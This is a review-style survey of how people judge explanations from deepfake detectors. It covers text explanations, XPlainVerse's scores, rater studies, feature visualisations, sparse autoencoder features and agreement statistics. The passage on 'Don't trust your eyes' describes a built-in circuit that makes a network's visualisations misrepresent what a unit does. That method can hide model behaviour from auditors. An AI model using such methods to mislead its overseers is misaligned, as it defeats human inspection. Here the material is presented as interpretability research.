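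Other systems use separate networks for the verdict and the explanation. All five finalists in the *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* took their verdicts from detectors built on the image encoder DINOv3 and their text from language models of the Qwen family, though some passed information from the detector to the text model.

Tariq, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *From Prediction to Explanation*, start from a heatmap.

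1. A detector estimates the probability that a face is fake, and Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for that estimate.
2. A captioning model receives the picture with the heatmap and describes the highlighted area, in phrases such as "irregular mouth geometry".
3. A larger language model turns the caption into a narrative for a particular reader, such as a journalist or a forensic analyst.

This gives the text some connection to the detector, but the heatmap shows only a location. The captioning model has to describe the flaw, which it learned to do from examples in which people had described flaws. If the detector had responded to traces of resampling around the mouth, the text could still be about the shape of the mouth.

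### A true sentence about the wrong cause

In the invented case of the politician's edited mouth, the detector responds to compression. Suppose a text model correctly adds that the teeth are blurred and the lower lip casts no shadow. These statements describe the edit but not the reason for the detector's score.

A single model that writes both the reason and the verdict can have the same problem. *XPlainVerse* asks models to write their reasoning before the label, so the reasoning could influence the label. But the model can still use the whole image when it writes the label, including traces that the reasoning never mentions.

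The paper's results suggest that this happens. Models fine-tuned on its data detected fakes from familiar generators very well and those from unfamiliar generators very badly. Simple classifiers built on three fixed image encoders showed the same pattern, scoring near chance on the new generators. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned models had learned traces specific to each generator instead of flaws in lighting or geometry. If so, their sentences about lighting and geometry did not describe what they had used to tell real from fake. This evidence is indirect, because newer generators may also leave fewer visible flaws, which would make a detector that relied on those flaws fail too.

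When an explanation names a cue, such as a missing shadow, an experimenter can test it more directly by adding the shadow and running the detector again. The repair may leave its own traces, like the filler in a deletion test. Pasting in the original pixels avoids this but also removes every other trace of the edit from that area, so a fall in the score would not show that the shadow was responsible. *XPlainVerse* and *FORGE* instead compare explanations with the picture, labels or other text.

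### References written with the answer at hand

*XPlainVerse* contains a million images, 530,000 of them manipulated. For most of these, a language model wrote an instruction for editing a real photograph and an image editor carried it out. Other models then listed the visible differences between the two pictures and compared the list with the instruction. The comparison rejected more than half of about 609,000 candidates, usually because the edit was missing or the editor had changed too much of the rest of the image. Without this check, many explanations would have described edits that weren't there.

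One of four vision-language models then wrote a detailed explanation of each remaining fake. It received the fake, the original photograph, the editing instruction and the list of differences. Its prompt was to write "as if you ONLY saw the generated image", using the other material only to decide where to look and making no claim that the fake itself did not support. Another prompt was for a simple explanation that a five-year-old could understand, without words such as "shadow" or "texture".

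In one example, an editor had changed the number on a microphone from 14 to 99. The detailed explanation describes the new digits as unnaturally sharp and flat compared with the worn surface around them. This may well be accurate, but a model that has been given the answer can produce a reason for it whether or not the digits look odd, even if the prompt tells it not to. Researchers could measure this by giving the model untouched photographs with false editing instructions and counting how often it describes flaws.

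The concern is practical because many of these fakes look convincing. When assessors judged single pictures without explanations, they labelled 46.1% of the fakes that had passed the check as manipulated and 44.9% as real. They labelled 32.7% of the real photographs as manipulated.

### Why assessors preferred the machine's version

Twelve people also wrote explanations for 2,000 of the fakes, with each fake shown beside the original photograph. Ten assessors from research groups at the authors' institutions then compared human and machine explanations of 30 pictures, giving 168 ratings on each criterion.

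| Criterion | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the picture | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.5% |
| Specificity | 67.3% | 7.8% | 24.9% |
| Completeness | 64.3% | 9.2% | 26.5% |
| Fewer unsupported claims | 47.3% | 25.5% | 27.2% |
| Overall | 61.8% | 8.2% | 30.0% |

The machine explanations won on every criterion, but their lead was largest on specificity and completeness, which favor detailed explanations, and smallest on avoiding unsupported claims. Assessors were instructed to rely only on the picture and text they were shown, so they could accept an exaggerated flaw if it sounded plausible.

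The result is good evidence that these ten researchers found the machine's explanations more acceptable, but weaker evidence that the explanations were more accurate. The researchers may also value detail more than most users would. They preferred the detailed explanations to the simple ones for technical analysis by 73.9% to 7.5%.

### EntityScore and EvidenceScore

Asking people to rate a million explanations is impractical, so *XPlainVerse* introduces two automatic scores that compare a detector's explanation with the reference.

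A language model first lists the entities and evidence claims in each text. Entities are the things the text uses as evidence, such as the letters on a sign. Evidence claims are observations about them, such as that metal bars pass through the letters. The language model then judges the share of items in the detector's text that the reference supports (precision, P) and the share of items in the reference that the detector's text covers (recall, R). The score is 2PR/(P + R), calculated separately for entities and evidence claims.

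Suppose the reference makes four claims and the detector's text makes two, one of which matches the reference. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and EvidenceScore is 0.33. A text that identifies the right letters but gives the wrong reason can get a high EntityScore, so using both scores distinguishes finding the right object from finding the right flaw.

The matching is lenient. In the paper's example, the reference describes letters on a sign as flat, the other text describes them as floating, and the claim still counts as covered. Neither score uses the picture or the detector's internal activity, so both measure agreement with a reference rather than truth.

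People's descriptions do not match very closely on these scores either. Five annotators independently described the same ten fakes, and their agreement was 0.5 on entities and 0.44 on evidence. Even with the original photographs for comparison, they often picked out different things or gave different reasons. A detector that scores 0.4 may therefore have found a valid flaw that the reference omits. However, ten pictures are too few to establish an upper limit for detector scores, and the agreement figures are not corrected for chance.

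The table shows how three models did on fakes from familiar and unfamiliar generators. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are fake with the share of fakes that the model flags. BERTScore measures text similarity by comparing the meanings of the words in two texts.

| Model | Generators | Detection F1 | Text similarity | EntityScore | EvidenceScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Familiar | 94.1% | 0.702 | 0.464 | 0.371 |
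| Qwen-3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Unfamiliar | 33.4% | 0.646 | 0.357 | 0.221 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | Familiar | 5.4% | 0.593 | 0.253 | 0.069 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | Unfamiliar | 7.8% | 0.591 | 0.274 | 0.061 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, not fine-tuned | Familiar | 75.3% | 0.630 | 0.313 | 0.170 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, not fine-tuned | Unfamiliar | 71.8% | 0.618 | 0.308 | 0.135 |

The fine-tuned model's text similarity fell by 8% on unfamiliar generators, while its EntityScore fell by 23% and its EvidenceScore by 40%. The paper infers that models stay fluent but lose the ability to ground their explanations in evidence.

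Text similarity seems steadier than EvidenceScore mainly because it varies over a narrower range. Before fine-tuning, the same model missed nearly all the fakes and still scored about 0.59 on text similarity. Fine-tuning raised that score by 0.109 on familiar generators and 0.055 on unfamiliar ones. It raised EvidenceScore by 0.302 and 0.160, so both gains were about half as large on unfamiliar generators.

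Detection collapsed at the same time. A model that classifies a fake as a real photograph generates reasons why it is real, and these can hardly match a reference about manipulation. Gemini-3-Flash, whose detection barely changed, kept almost the same EntityScore and lost only a little on EvidenceScore. Scoring only the fakes that a model correctly detected would show whether its explanations got worse or whether it only misclassified more images.

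The 2026 challenge used these scores to rank its entries. Detection and explanations each counted for half of the final mark. The average of EntityScore and EvidenceScore made up 60% of the explanation mark, and text similarity and readability made up the rest. The two new scores were useful because the finalists' detailed explanations had nearly the same text similarity (0.696 to 0.706), while their EvidenceScores ranged from 0.344 to 0.421. The team Antvengers had the best detector, but Pixel Sleuth won because its explanations scored higher.

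Pixel Sleuth had trained its text model with rewards for grounded evidence, so some of its lead may come from training for the kind of score that decided the contest. The formula also averages detection and explanation, so an entry that did well on both would lose nothing if its text had no connection to its detector. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* paper reports no human ratings of the entries and leaves to future work the question of whether explanations help people verify pictures.

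### Blinded ratings on three scales

Kundu and colleagues did ask people to rate explanations, using a more careful protocol than most. They sampled 300 image-explanation pairs, half from DD-VQA, a collection of manipulated faces, and half from DVF, a collection of AI-generated video. They also collected explanations of the same images from several systems. Three graduate students rated all the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one, and the order was shuffled for every image. The students came from the wider lab but had not worked on the project, and an expert in image forensics had trained them for 90 minutes.

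They gave each explanation three separate scores from 1 to 5.

- **Faithfulness** was whether the cues in the explanation were visible in the image. A 1 meant several confident claims about flaws that weren't there, and a 5 meant that the rater could verify every cue.
- **Specificity** was whether the explanation named a particular region and flaw, such as the iris of the left eye being asymmetric, or only spoke in generalities.
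- **Forensic helpfulness** was whether an investigator could use the explanation to decide where to look next.

Separate scales are a good idea because a sentence's precision doesn't determine whether it is true. The raters agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was 0.74 for faithfulness, 0.71 for specificity and 0.68 for helpfulness.

The table shows the results for manipulated faces. The last column gives the share of explanations that describe at least one authentic part of the face as manipulated, based on a separate check against the dataset's labels.

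| System | Detection accuracy | Faithfulness | Specificity | Helpfulness | Wrongly names an authentic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-TI | 87.5% | 3.04 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 41.2% |
| ForgerySleuth | 89.4% | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.85 | 39.7% |
| FakeShield | 90.9% | 3.08 | 2.84 | 2.95 | 36.4% |
| FORGE without the second encoder | 88.2% | 3.58 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 28.9% |
| FORGE | 94.1% | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4.12 | 12.7% |

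A detector can be accurate and still give poor explanations. FakeShield was more accurate than the reduced version of FORGE, but its explanations got lower ratings and more often described an authentic part of the face as fake. More than a third of the explanations from three fairly accurate detectors contained this kind of error, which is a strong reason not to accept an explanation just because the verdict is right.

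The labels behind the last column, however, come from human annotators' descriptions of which parts looked fake, not from tampering masks. A face swap replaces most of the face, so some of the "authentic" parts were probably replaced but look convincing. The face collection also comes from FaceForensics++, whose fakes date from 2019 and often have obvious flaws, so raters may find it harder to verify cues in newer fakes.

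### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

The faithfulness scale in this study measures whether a statement about the image is true, which differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Raters would give a high score to an explanation that mentions the politician's blurred teeth, even though the detector had responded to compression.

| Source | Term | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | Faithfulness | Whether the cue is visible in the image |
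| *XPlainVerse* | Reasoning fidelity | Whether the entities and evidence match a reference text |
| Tariq and colleagues | Faithful | Whether a heatmap reflects the detector |

Kundu and colleagues present their ratings as evidence that the system reaches its conclusions "for the right reasons", but the ratings cannot show why the system reached its verdict. The raters had only the image, the question and the text, so every rating would have stayed the same if someone had swapped the detector for a completely different one and kept the sentences.

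They do show whether the flaw is there for a fact-checker to point out to readers. Calling the scale "visual accuracy" would have made this clear.

### Simpler words and longer stories

Explanations from these systems are often too technical for the public. *LayLens* (2025) addresses this with a tool that takes a mask and a technical explanation from FakeShield and uses a vision-language model to rewrite the explanation in plain language, with an emoji for each suspicious region. An image editor then produces a plausible version of the original picture, which the user can compare with the uploaded image.

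The 15 participants, 11 of whom already knew what deepfakes were, preferred the simplified explanation in 65.3% of cases and said it took less mental effort in 81.3%. The gains in ease (p < 0.001) and clarity (p = 0.01) were significant, but the gain in perceived accuracy was not (p = 0.30).

That pattern makes sense, since rewriting an explanation adds no new evidence. But 15 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the study measured only how accurate the explanations seemed. If FakeShield flags an authentic part of a face as fake, as it did in more than a third of its explanations in the *FORGE* tests, the simpler version may repeat the mistake in more readable words.

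The reconstructed picture has a similar weakness. Participants found the comparison helpful in 69.3% of cases, but the "original" is the editor's guess, based on the explanation. If the tool wrongly flagged a real photograph, it could still produce a different-looking original that never existed. The study included no real photographs, so it could not show how people would react to this.

Tariq and colleagues asked six non-experts to rate their whole system, including the picture, the heatmap, the caption and the narrative. The average scores out of 5 were 4.5 for usefulness, 4.0 for understandability and 4.0 for "explainability", meaning how well the explanation conveyed the reasoning behind the model's output. Nobody rated the heatmap without the narrative, so the scores do not measure what the text added. The participants also had no way of knowing the model's reasoning.

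One participant praised the analysis of "the altered features, like the yellow eyes (from GradCAM)". Heatmaps often use yellow for important areas, so the participant may have meant that the heatmap marked the eyes, or may have mistaken the colour of the overlay for a flaw in the face. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM maps are not always faithful and that the language model can write plausible falsehoods. In their system, an unfaithful map can lead to a false narrative, because the narrative builds on the map.

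### What a named cue is worth

The best argument for written explanations is that people can detect errors in them. If the explanation is that the digits on a microphone are too clean, a fact-checker can enlarge the digits, compare them with the logo beside them and look for other footage of the same event. A heatmap over the microphone gives the fact-checker no comparable claim to check. The agreement among the raters in *FORGE* suggests that people with some training can make such checks fairly consistently, at least when the flaws are visible.

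But a visible cue, such as a missing shadow, is evidence of manipulation only if it is more common in fakes than in real photographs. The explanations in these studies don't include those frequencies, and the assessors who labelled a third of real photographs as manipulated evidently found suspicious details in unedited pictures.

Language models can also supply reasons for the opposite verdict. For real photographs, *XPlainVerse* asked for a short and convincing explanation of why the picture looks authentic. One example in its prompt cites tiny scratches on a wooden desk, which a generated image could also show. A reader who sees only the explanation for the detector's verdict doesn't learn how convincing an explanation the same model could have written for the opposite one.

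Aziz's thesis on hate-speech classification suggested that fluent wording may make such reasons more persuasive without making them better. A moderator can catch invented flaws by checking that each cited cue is present, but confirming the cues, even in many explanations, doesn't show whether the detector relied on them for its verdicts.

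## Human judgement of the features a model uses

A feature-level explanation starts from a number that the detector computes. The assessor has to work out what that number represents and whether it affects the verdict. A text model, by contrast, can describe blurred teeth without any access to the detector that flagged the picture.

### Measurements and learned units

Some detectors take named measurements as input, such as how often a person blinks or how noise varies across the picture. The assessor sees a table that ranks the measurements by their contribution to the score. Here is an invented example for a video that scores 0.91 with a detector whose average score is 0.50. The contributions are SHAP values, so they add up to the difference between the two scores, 0.41.

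| Measurement | This video | Typical real video | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks per minute | 3 | 17 | +0.24 |
| Noise difference between face and background | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.15 |
| Head movement | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.02 |

Each measurement has a formula that a person wrote, so its meaning is fixed, and the assessor can count the blinks. It can still be unclear what a measurement is evidence of. For example, Kuturin and colleagues noted that compression also affects noise statistics.

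A network also learns features that nobody chose. Each layer has many pattern detectors, called units, and a unit's activation is the number it produces for a picture. The assessor sees the pictures that activate a unit most, often with heatmaps showing where it responds, and a proposed label such as "blurred teeth". The assessor then has three things to judge.

| Judgement | Question | Evidence needed |
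|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the pictures that activate the unit have something in common? | Example pictures |
| Label | Is it blurred teeth, or just open mouths? | More examples, with and without blurred teeth |
| Effect | Does the unit change the verdict? | An experiment on the detector |

For a named measurement, the formula mostly settles the first two.

### Which picture activates the unit more?

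Asking people to rate a unit's examples would show only whether they think they understand the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used a test with a known answer in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

1. They ran a large set of photographs through a network and recorded how strongly each one activated the unit.
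2. They showed participants nine reference pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly.
3. They added two new photographs, one from each extreme, and asked which one activated the unit strongly.
4. They checked the answer against the recorded activations. Guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers wanted to evaluate feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures made by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of random noise to raise a unit's activation. Supporters argued that these pictures isolate what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph contains many other things.

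Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider (72% with synthetic references, 91% with photographs), and experts did no better than laypeople. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic references were.

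These figures are close to the best that people could do, because the new photographs came from the extremes. Borowski and colleagues also write that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

### Harder versions of the test

People may recognise which pictures strongly activate a unit without knowing what in those pictures activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

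Participants were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% of the time with any kind of reference. Synthetic reference pictures had no significant advantage over photographs. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63% of the time, so the references added little to common sense.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the original test again in a larger study, with 767 units from nine models and more than 130,000 responses. When the references were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Newer, larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

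The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by taking the new photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation rather than from the very extremes. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. Participants had evidently learned what a unit's most extreme pictures have in common, but knowing this is little help in predicting how the unit responds to ordinary pictures, which are most of what a moderator sees.

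Even the 80% comes partly from elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for two of the same models but replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The weakly activating references show what the unit does not respond to, which can be enough to rule out one of the two photographs.

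ResNet-50 originally scored higher than ViT-B/32 (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. Scores from this test therefore need a control for each model, just as deletion scores need to be compared with a random order of removal.

### Visualisations that show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic visualisation can have nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They built a small circuit into a trained network, using one existing unit that responded to feathers and another that responded to doughnuts. A classifier with 99.49% accuracy determined whether the input was a natural photograph or a synthetic picture. The circuit passed on the feather unit's activation for photographs and the doughnut unit's for synthetic pictures. A visualisation of the new unit would therefore show doughnuts, although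 on photographs the unit responded only to feathers.

Applying this method to the whole final layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations without changing that network's accuracy. A company could use these methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues do not know how realistic that threat is.

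Their check on an unaltered network is more relevant to everyday use. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the overlap was about as low as the overlap between photographs of unrelated classes.

They also proved a limit on what a visualisation can guarantee. A perfect visualisation shows where a unit's activation is highest or lowest, but not how the activation varies in between. For example, x⁴ and 1 − (1 − x)⁴ both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0.06 and the second is 0.94. Always guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activation gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the visualisations can guarantee a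 smaller error.

This result concerns the worst case. Borowski and colleagues' participants did learn something from synthetic pictures of ordinary units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and confirming any findings with other evidence. Photographs from the top of a unit's ranking need the same caution because they are also extremes.

### Sparse autoencoder features

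One unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as teeth and window blinds, because networks can represent more features than they have units. In that case, no label fits. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations e as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a candidate feature, and z measures how active it is. Training keeps most z values at zero. In Colin and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, the autoencoders for most of the models represented the 768 numbers for each image patch with 38 active features out of 7,680. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

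The study tested this hope on six vision transformers with 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic visualisation of a feature and nine pictures that strongly activated it, with heatmaps. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. They could not answer by ruling out a second picture. The table shows median scores. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model.

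| Model | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, though it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. DINOv2 would have ranked first in a survey where people only rated how well they understood the features.

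The bottom four are general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks, including deepfake detection. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* finalists adapted DINOv3 in this way. People found the features of all four harder to understand than those of ViT-B, which is the same size. This result may not hold exactly for deepfake detectors, because the study used everyday photographs and adapting a model to faces could change its features.

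Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand. Across the six models, the correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. If that holds for detectors, a trace spread over a whole generated picture would be among the hardest features to recognise. The study also concludes that interpretability is unrelated to a model's performance, but six models are too few to show this, since even a correlation of −0.77 was not statistically significant.

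### Naming a feature and predicting it

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to name what two autoencoder features responded to and then predict how active each would be in new pictures. Most people correctly named "branches" and "water". Their predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, which suggests that a correct label can still leave out much of what determines a feature's activation.

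A language model that was given only captions of the image patches did better on the same task (0.66 and 0.88). Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that their automatic score captures the quality of explanations as people perceive it, based on a correlation of 0.62 between human and machine scores over 14 pictures (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but the result covers only two features, both easy to name, so it doesn't show how the score would behave on obscure ones. The score was also unrelated to an established measure of whether a feature has a single meaning, across 27 combinations of autoencoder, model and dataset. Developers who rely on one automatic score could therefore reach a different conclusion with another.

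Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, check labels without a new user study. They match features to concepts that people have already annotated, then alter the relevant attribute and test whether the matched feature responds. This tests a label better than more examples would, because blurred teeth usually appear with an open mouth in photographs, so examples alone may not show which one the feature responds to. They found that giving the autoencoder more features can make the match between features and concepts worse.

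### Labels written by a language model

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) automates the labelling. The system uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to find the five units most relevant to a prediction, then collects pictures that represent each unit. GPT-4o describes what these pictures have in common and explains how that pattern appears in the new picture. Twenty-one volunteers judged the results for eight photographs by marking four statements about each unit "agree", "not sure" or "disagree". The table shows the percentage who agreed.

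| Statement | All five units | Top-ranked unit | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes a pattern in the example pictures | 78% | 94% | 70–77% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas in the new picture | 61% | 85% | 52–58% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 92% | 58–63% |
| That explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 92% | 56–58% |

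The first two rows both concern the label. GPT-4o wrote it while looking at the example pictures, so it fits them better than the new picture. Readers cannot tell from the 61% what went wrong in the other cases. The label may have been too narrow, the unit may have had several meanings, or the heatmap may have marked the wrong place.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. For example, a unit labelled "wooden cylindrical objects" highlighted the French fries beside a cheeseburger. GPT-4o produced the explanation that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. This may well be correct, but the prompt listed possible links, including things that often occur together, so GPT-4o could have produced a reason for many mismatches. Giving volunteers some descriptions of other units would have shown how readily they accept such reasons. None of the four statements tests whether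 the unit affected the prediction.

### Can faithfulness and clarity rise together?

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) argue that making explanations more faithful can also make them easier to understand. Their method uses a language model to list attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak, and a segmentation model to find them in pictures. It then calculates a direction in the network's activations for each attribute by subtracting the average activation for other attributes from the average for that one.

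Fifty-eight people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and tried to match it to one of five sets of examples. They also said which concepts they could recognise. The table compares ConEx with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD, which find concepts without starting from words. The faithfulness scores come from versions of the insertion and deletion tests that reveal or hide whole concepts.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Concepts matched | Concepts recognised |
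|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 34% | 62% |
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 72% | 70% |

ConEx came first on every measure, so one method can do well on both faithfulness and clarity to people. But the more faithful method did not always have the clearer concepts. MCD was more faithful than ACE on both tests, yet people matched its concepts much less often (a significant difference, p = 0.028). They recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). With only three methods, the results cannot establish a general relationship in either direction.

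A simpler explanation for ConEx's clarity is that its concepts began as words people know. This would be a drawback when explaining a detector that uses a shortcut. ConEx discards attributes that cover too little of the object, so it would probably discard snow as a concept for wolves, and a language model is unlikely to list "extra round of compression" as an attribute of a fake face. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations, but if the model itself relies on such a correlation, the explanation should show it.

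### Switching a feature off

People can judge coherence and labels from examples, provided the examples include ordinary and weakly activating pictures as well as extreme ones. Examples cannot show whether a feature affects the verdict. Suppose the last step of a detector is a weighted sum:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The pictures that most activate feature 1 depend only on z₁. If its weight w₁ changes from 3 to 0, the feature stops affecting the score, but the same pictures still activate it most. An assessor therefore cannot learn about the weight from these pictures, however many they study.

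In this simple case, a developer can read the weight directly. Features in earlier layers affect the score through many later steps, so the developer has to intervene to see their effect. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore requires that explanations be understandable, be testable through controlled experiments and allow precise changes to a model's behaviour. With a sparse autoencoder, the developer can subtract only one feature's part, zₖdₖ, from the layer's activations and run the remaining layers again. For the politician's edited mouth, removing a feature that responds to compression lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.30, while removing "blurred teeth" might lower it only to 0.96.

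The squares in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study showed which part of a photograph activated a unit, but not how the unit affected the network's output. ConEx measures a concept's effect on the output by blanking the region where the concept appears and recording the fall in the predicted probability. Blanking the politician's mouth would remove any compression traces there along with the teeth, so the fall could be due to either.

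Switching a feature off can also mislead. If two features both respond to compression and either is enough for a "fake" verdict, removing only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so a developer should also remove related features together. Removing a large feature may disturb the network regardless of what the feature means. Subtracting a random direction of the same size gives a baseline for that disturbance.

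## How to validate human judgements of explanations

When researchers use people's judgements to measure the quality of explanations, those judgements have to be repeatable and have to measure what the researchers say they measure. Repeatable judgements can still fail the second requirement, just as a bathroom scale can show 80 kg every morning for someone who weighs 70 kg.

Most explainable AI papers don't collect human judgements of explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers, of which 128 included some form of human evaluation. The search relied on terms such as "user experiments", so it may have missed some studies, but it would have had to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

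### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors independently look at 100 heatmaps and accept or reject each one as an explanation of the detector's verdict.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They give the same answer for 85 maps, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But both of them accept nearly everything, and two people who did that without looking at the maps would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

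κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person accepts. By chance, both people would accept at a rate of 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 and both would reject at a rate of 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.7812. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

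The rejections show why the lower figure is fairer. Of the 20 maps that at least one assessor rejected, both rejected only 5. If one of them were used to filter out bad maps, the results would be quite different depending on which one it was.

Kappa also depends on the mix of maps. If the same two people had agreed on 43 acceptances and 42 rejections, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.85 but kappa would be 0.70. A low kappa can therefore mean that the set contained hardly any bad maps, so it helps to publish the full table. The estimate is also rough, since with 100 maps the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.31 runs from about 0.05 to 0.58.

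Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but also handles more than two assessors, missing ratings, and scales on which 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Some published agreement figures, such as those for the annotators of *XPlainVerse*, aren't corrected for chance agreement. Researchers can also show each assessor a few maps twice, some days apart, because assessors who disagree with their own earlier answers can't agree reliably with anyone else.

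### People who agree and are wrong

Two assessors can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong. If both believe that fakes have flaws around the mouth, they will accept every map that highlights a mouth and reject the rest, regardless of what the detector relied on. Recruiting ten more people with the same belief would not correct this error, although it would make the result look stronger.

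One way to test assessors' judgements is to mix in heatmaps that the researchers know to be wrong. Suppose assessors accept 78% of the real maps, but also accept 74% of maps from a scrambled copy of the detector. The assessors find the real maps highly acceptable but can barely tell them from the scrambled ones.

A standard measure of this ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from research on how well people detect faint signals:

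d′ = z(share of real maps accepted) − z(share of wrong maps accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here z(0.78) is 0.77 and z(0.74) is 0.64, so d′ is about 0.13. On the usual assumptions, someone with that score would pick the real map out of a pair about 54% of the time. If the assessors had accepted only 20% of the scrambled maps, d′ would be 1.61 and they would pick correctly about 87% of the time.

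Unlike a simple acceptance rate, d′ separates discrimination from leniency. A stricter assessor who accepted 30% of the real maps and 26% of the scrambled ones would score 0.12, almost the same as the lenient group. This matters because telling people that some of the maps are wrong will probably make them stricter, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in skill. As with kappa, small samples give imprecise estimates. With 100 maps of each kind, the 95% interval around 0.13 would run from roughly −0.25 to 0.51.

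The result also depends on how the wrong maps are wrong.

| Wrong map | What might give it away |
|---|---|
| A map made for another picture | Its shape does not fit anything in this one |
| A map from a scrambled copy of the detector | It may look noisy or patchy |
| A blob in the centre | It is the same in every picture |
| A map from a detector that relies on a different cue | Possibly nothing |

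Assessors who reject misplaced outlines may still accept a tidy map from the wrong detector, which is the mistake a moderator is most likely to face. The central blob is worth including because, in tests by Kuturin and colleagues, it matched tampering masks about as well as the best real map. Researchers should also calculate d′ separately for each kind of wrong map, because an average could hide a complete failure on the hardest kind.

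Explanations can also be partly wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 200 people to explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Comparing these groups can show how wrong an explanation has to be before it affects people.

All of this assumes that assessors should accept the "real" maps. But a map can come from the right detector and the right picture and still be unfaithful, and assessors are then correct to reject it. The real maps should therefore pass a deletion test before anyone uses them to grade people.

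### Which question the map answers

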